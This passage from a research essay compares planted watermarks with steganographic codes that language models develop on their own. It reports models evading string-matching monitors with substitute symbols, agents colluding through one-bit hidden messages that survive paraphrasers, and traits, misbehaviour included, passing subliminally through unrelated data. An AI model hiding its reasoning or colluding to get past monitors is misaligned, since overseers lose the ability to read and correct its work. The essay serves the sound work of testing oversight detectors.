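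### Clean baselines that contain a watermark

Production watermarks also make emergent codes harder to study. If Anthropic had not announced its watermark, a researcher who found that Claude's choice of fruit depended on the last digit of a number might reasonably have suspected a hidden code. Researchers could also mistake an unintended pattern for a watermark. The invisible Unicode characters that people found in ChatGPT's output in 2025 might have looked like a deliberate watermark, but OpenAI said they were a by-product of training.

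Anyone who collects a baseline of normal text from deployed models may now be collecting watermarked text. Removing everything a keyed detector flags doesn't solve this. Suppose half the texts in a collection are watermarked, each text is 200 tokens long, and the detector performs as it did for Nemecek and colleagues, catching 39% of watermarked texts with a 1% false-alarm rate. After filtering, 38% of the remaining texts would still be watermarked.

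Text from before August 2026 is a safer baseline for Claude, though not for Gemini. But older text usually comes from older models, so a detector trained to separate it from new text might learn differences in style, the watermark or both. Changing the temperature on one of the six older Claude models doesn't dependably switch the watermark off, since Anthropic states only that the watermark may be unreliable in that case. It would also alter the wording for reasons unrelated to the watermark.

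Even a model that uses ordinary sampling may have learned another company's watermark by training on that company's watermarked text. Researchers searching for emergent codes could easily mistake the resulting pattern for one.

A provider can distinguish its own watermark from a code in the model's weights by changing the key, because only the word preferences created by the watermark will change. An outsider can check whether a pattern appeared when the provider started watermarking, but only with responses to the same prompts from before that date. It is now too late to collect unwatermarked responses from any listed Claude model, except perhaps by asking Anthropic to turn the watermark off.

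## How encodings that models develop themselves differ from planted ones

Changing the key separates a provider's watermark from a code in the model's own weights, but it doesn't show what such a code would look like. The best evidence of that comes from experiments in which nobody supplied a code. In some, researchers created a pressure or an incentive and a code developed. In others, information passed between models through data that seemed unrelated to that information.

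### Substitutes for forbidden words

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tasks where written reasoning helps. A model earned reward for correct answers and lost some when its reasoning contained forbidden words, which a simple monitoring program detected by searching for the exact strings. The forbidden words represented talk of misbehaviour, which a developer might be tempted to train away.

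In a multiplication task, the researchers first banned the asterisk, and the model wrote "times" instead. When they banned that and several similar words, it switched to a raised dot. After they banned about 70 terms, it settled on a Unicode character that looks like an asterisk but wasn't on the list, and anyone could still follow the working.

The second task was to keep track of a coin through a series of flips without writing "Heads" or "Tails". One model replaced the words with R and L, while models in other runs used S and D, or P and D. In the main experiment, only one of three training runs produced a code in the time allowed.

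To check whether the model depended on its letters, Skaf and colleagues started its reasoning with either R or L, regardless of what the coin had shown. Accuracy fell from 98% to 56% and 55%, but stayed at 98% when they supplied the same opening words without a letter. If the supplied letter was wrong in half of the 320 problems, a model that always followed it would score about 50%. This model must then have followed the wrong letter roughly nine times in ten, so it needed the code to succeed.

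In the third task, the model answered questions about what characters in short stories believed or intended, and the penalty applied to the characters' names. The model replaced many of them with nicknames and other stand-ins. It did the same with names that had never come up in training, so it had learned a general way of avoiding names and not just a list of substitutes.

These experiments show that a fairly ordinary training pressure can produce a code that the model relies on. But the codes only had to get past a string search. Schulz and colleagues note that the reasoning stayed legible, so a language model reading the traces would have had a good chance of understanding them.

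Reasoning inside innocent-looking text seems much harder to learn. When Schulz and colleagues trained a Qwen model to do this with a code they supplied, it got 69% of the hidden intermediate values right, where guessing would give 50%. The same model learned almost perfectly to hide values it had been given and to reason in an undisguised code. Letting it design its own code didn't help with hidden reasoning. The exception was a task with many arbitrary choices in the answer, where GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any working. Codes that models develop themselves may therefore be more likely to be short messages or open substitutions than long hidden calculations, except in text with many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program.

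### Collusion that training rewards

A hidden message can be useful even if it contains no reasoning. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2025) studied whether agents would start sending such messages because it brought them more reward. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the experiment, and collusion emerged in both. In one, training changed the models' weights. In the other, the weights stayed fixed, while separate learner models used batches of labelled results to rewrite the agents' instructions.

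Some of the resulting codes hid a single bit in the answer to an algebra problem. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that codes optimised against paraphrasers still gave the right bit more than 90% of the time. If both values of the bit are equally likely, 90% accuracy conveys about 0.53 bits per message.

This is within the limit that Roger and Greenblatt estimated for paraphrased answers, but the agents needed only one bit. A paraphraser that removes 99% of a long planted message could fail completely against a one-bit code.

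### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported one of these effects, subliminal learning, in *Nature* in 2026. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that referred to the trait. They then trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers that had learned to misbehave also passed on their misbehaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

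Of all the emergent signals, this one most resembles a watermark, because it consists of slight preferences spread over thousands of texts and is not noticeable in any one of them. But nobody designed a code or instructed the teacher to send a message.

Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary English. A teacher model biased towards dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, and the researchers kept only the faithful paraphrases. Student models trained on these paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of an unbiased teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and under 4 for three other animals. Sentences that insulted dolphins had almost the same effect, at 18 points. The biased teacher did the paraphrasing, so these results don't show that the signal survives a paraphrasing defence. A neutral paraphraser might well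 remove it.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. When all of a student's weights could change freely, it named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When it was trained with a rank-1 adapter, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a single direction, it did so 87% of the time.

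*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA adapters and was strongest at medium adapter sizes. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size and found that the effect weakened as the adapter grew. Students without an adapter could also acquire the trait, but needed far more data.

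### Planted and emergent codes compared

The table compares these signals with an ordinary token watermark that a tester adds during sampling.

| Property | Ordinary watermark | Signals that nobody planted | Could a better plant close the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inserts the signal | The tester's software | The model, as a result of training or interaction | Partly, by training the signal into the weights |
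| Load-bearing | No | Often, though not for transmitted traits | Yes, with a payload that the task requires |
| Who holds the key | The tester | A partner or a similar model, and perhaps no person | Partly, with trained codes and several monitors |
| Capacity | Grows with length and entropy | About one bit per message or step in the best-known cases | Yes, by making the plant smaller |
| Level of language | Choice of tokens | Symbols, names, vocabulary and possibly meaning | Only for levels the tester thinks of |
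| Stability over time | Fixed until the key changes | Varies between training runs and contexts | Mostly, by varying keys and contexts |
| Adaptation to the detector | None | Possible during training or interaction | Partly, with plants that change |

### Origin, purpose and key

A tester can move a watermark from the sampling software into a model's weights by training the model on watermarked text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* detected this effect in 2024, even when only 1% of the training data carried a watermark. In *TextSeal*'s test with reasoning traces, a 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote watermarked answers to 5,000 mathematics problems, and a 3-billion-parameter student trained on the correct solutions. All three watermarks tested left a clear trace in the student's predictions. In the strongest result, the probability of matching the key this closely by chance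 was about 10⁻¹¹⁰.

But the tester still chose the pattern, and probes that detected planted collusion have transferred only partly to collusion that arose by itself.

A tester could imitate self-developed encodings more closely by letting a code develop in a small, closed experiment, under the kind of pressure that Skaf and colleagues applied. Because the tester would not choose the code, they would need a check like the supplied letters to establish that one existed. Many training runs might produce no code, but the positive test cases would not be limited to codes the tester had thought of.

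A model doesn't need an ordinary watermark to do its task. In the *TextSeal* experiment, students trained on watermarked traces solved 75% to 80% of school mathematics problems, compared with 76% for the student trained on unmarked ones. A tester can plant a signal that the model does need by hiding the answer to a question in the watermark's payload, as in the trial of the steganographic gap. Some planted signals should still be useless to the model, because the encodings that models develop themselves can be useless to them too. The owl-loving teacher, for example, didn't need its hidden signal to continue a list of numbers.

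The key is harder to imitate with a planted watermark. In subliminal learning, the nearest equivalent to a key is the base model that teacher and student share. Feng and colleagues report that transfer is strongest when the two share a base model and only weak when they don't. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, another 2026 paper, argues that where the signal travels in the model affects how much transfer depends on shared starting weights, and limits which kinds of audit can find the signal.

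Similar models may also understand each other without exchanging a key. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a GPT model had to describe images in a covert language of its own. A second GPT model, which had developed its covert language separately, beat an uninformed overseer by 12 percentage points on one set of images. Qwen and Pixtral models in the same role beat the overseer by only 2 and 4 points.

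A watermark with a secret key is equally unreadable to every monitor that lacks the key, but a monitor's chance of reading a code that a model developed itself may depend on how closely the monitor is related to that model. Trials with keyed watermarks therefore can't show which monitor is most likely to read such a code. A code trained into a model's weights is a better test, as long as both related and unrelated monitors are tried.

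### Capacity and level of language

The emergent codes found so far are small. The coin-tracking model needed one bit per flip, and Mathew and colleagues' agents needed one bit per message. Subliminal learning has mostly transmitted simple preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that teachers prompted to have a preference meaningfully influenced their students in only one of four models, and that the method did not work at all for a statement such as "AI is superior to humans". *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that much of a preference could still pass to a student that matched only a small random part of the teacher's internal state. Transfer largely disappeared only when that part was a single number.

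An ordinary watermark affects word choices throughout a text, whereas a one-bit message might require changing only one word. A monitor that detects the watermark could easily miss the message. Testers can test for this by also planting single bits and very weak watermarks.

The level of language at which a signal is encoded is a more serious problem, as the paraphrasing experiments showed for codes in formatting and meaning. Even a signal in vocabulary may take an unexpected form. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied answers to ordinary questions from a teacher model with a hidden preference, after filters had removed every explicit mention of what it preferred. To identify the preference, they averaged numerical representations of all the answers, subtracted the average for clean answers, and looked for the words nearest to the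 result.

With clean answers from the same teacher, this method found a related word for 97% of the true topics, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. With clean answers from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. The signal was a property of the whole dataset, so a monitor reading one answer at a time could have missed it. The signal also depended on the teacher. When the trait was a fondness for the United Kingdom, the nearest words included "telly" and "bloke" with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, but "Antiques" and "Vintage" with a Gemma model. A detector calibrated on the GPT-4.1 dataset might learn to look for British slang.

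Testers can plant signals above the level of words. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a watermark carried by the form of a model's answers and by its problem-solving strategy. A student model acquires the watermark from an evaluator's scores, without seeing a teacher's examples. This would test a paraphraser much better than a token watermark, because a faithful paraphrase should preserve the strategy. But testers can plant signals only at levels they have thought of, much as some real software bugs had no counterpart among the mutants, the artificial bugs planted to evaluate software tests.

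### Stability and adaptation

Emergent codes are less stable than a watermark with a fixed key. In Skaf and colleagues' experiments, different training runs produced codes with different letters, so a detector trained to look for R and L would have missed S and D.

A transmitted trait can also depend on context. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, the best version of the student named wolves 98% of the time. Without a system prompt, it did so 13% of the time, compared with 9% for the untrained model, so an auditor who tested it without the prompt would have found almost no sign of the preference.

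Planted watermarks can reproduce most of this variation. The tester can change the key between traces, or switch the watermark on only after certain prompts, and then check whether the auditor examines enough contexts to find it. To reproduce gradual changes of meaning, such as those in o3's use of "watchers", the tester would need a series of planted watermarks from successive stages of training.

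Adaptation to the detector is harder to reproduce with a planted watermark. A watermark stays the same after a monitor detects it, whereas Skaf and colleagues' multiplication model found a new symbol each time they extended the list. Agents communicating with each other can also adapt without any change to their weights. Dineen and colleagues found that paraphrasing cut an established channel's accuracy from 98.8% to 45%, but pairs that communicated through a paraphraser from the start still reached 75% to 87.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

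A tester who planted a fixed code and measured only the first drop would have greatly overestimated the paraphraser's effectiveness. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) uses a better kind of plant, a test adversary that changes its encoding as the detector learns. The results still depend on which encodings the adversary can try, and a model in a long training run may find others.

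### How much the untested codes matter

Suppose that 30% of the hidden codes that matter work through the choice of tokens, and that a detector catches 95% of these. If s is its unknown sensitivity to all the others, its total sensitivity is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × s = 0.285 + 0.70 × s

Since s can be anything from 0 to 1, total sensitivity can be anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%. This range is 70 percentage points wide because 70% of the codes are untested. Planting ten thousand more token watermarks would make the 95% estimate more precise but leave the range almost as wide.

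The two ends of the range would justify very different levels of trust in a trace that raises no alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the odds that such a trace contains a code fall by a factor of 66 if total sensitivity is 98.5%, but by a factor of only 1.4 if it is 28.5%.

Testing other kinds of code narrows the range for total sensitivity, even when the detector does poorly on them. If codes based on meaning make up another 40% of cases and the detector catches a fifth of them, the lower limit rises by 8 points. The untested share falls to 30%, so total sensitivity must lie between 36.5% and 66.5%.

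The range also rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the detector does as well on emergent token codes as on planted ones. If it catches only 60% of the emergent ones, the range becomes 18% to 88%. The second is that the share of token codes is known. The 30% figure is a guess based on few confirmed cases, and if the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, total sensitivity could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%.

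A detector could realistically have zero sensitivity to some kinds of code. Denamganaï's detector rewords a message between two agents and measures how much more the rewording changes the partner's next action than an outsider's. In simulated markets, the first letter of one seller's message signalled to another whether to keep or lower its price. The average difference was 0.59 with this planted code alone and about zero in markets without a code. Denamganaï also proves that the difference is zero for any code carried entirely by meaning, if the paraphraser preserves meaning perfectly. If the other 70% of codes were of this kind, the detector would miss all of them, however well it detected the planted letters.

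### What a failed test can establish

The best argument for planted signals is that missing an easy, visible one shows a detector is weak, whatever emergent codes look like. A monitor that overlooks a text full of strange characters is unlikely to notice a subtle change of vocabulary. Similarly, if a paraphraser leaves a code in upper- and lower-case headings intact, as happened with the milder prompt in Anwar and colleagues' experiment, it has a clear flaw even if we don't understand emergent codes. These tests cost little, so a developer could use them to reject bad detectors before paying for more realistic trials.

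This argument applies only if that kind of detector can pick up the signal and is designed to find it. It therefore doesn't cover undetectable watermarks, and it doesn't cover ordinary watermarks when the test is for load-bearing codes.

Missing easy planted watermarks lowers the upper limit on a detector's total sensitivity. Suppose the detector catches only 20% of easy token watermarks, and emergent token codes are at least as hard to find. If token codes make up 30% of cases, total sensitivity can't exceed 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70, or 76%, even if the detector catches every other kind of code. If the detector instead caught every watermark and did equally well on emergent token codes, that would guarantee a total sensitivity of only 30%.
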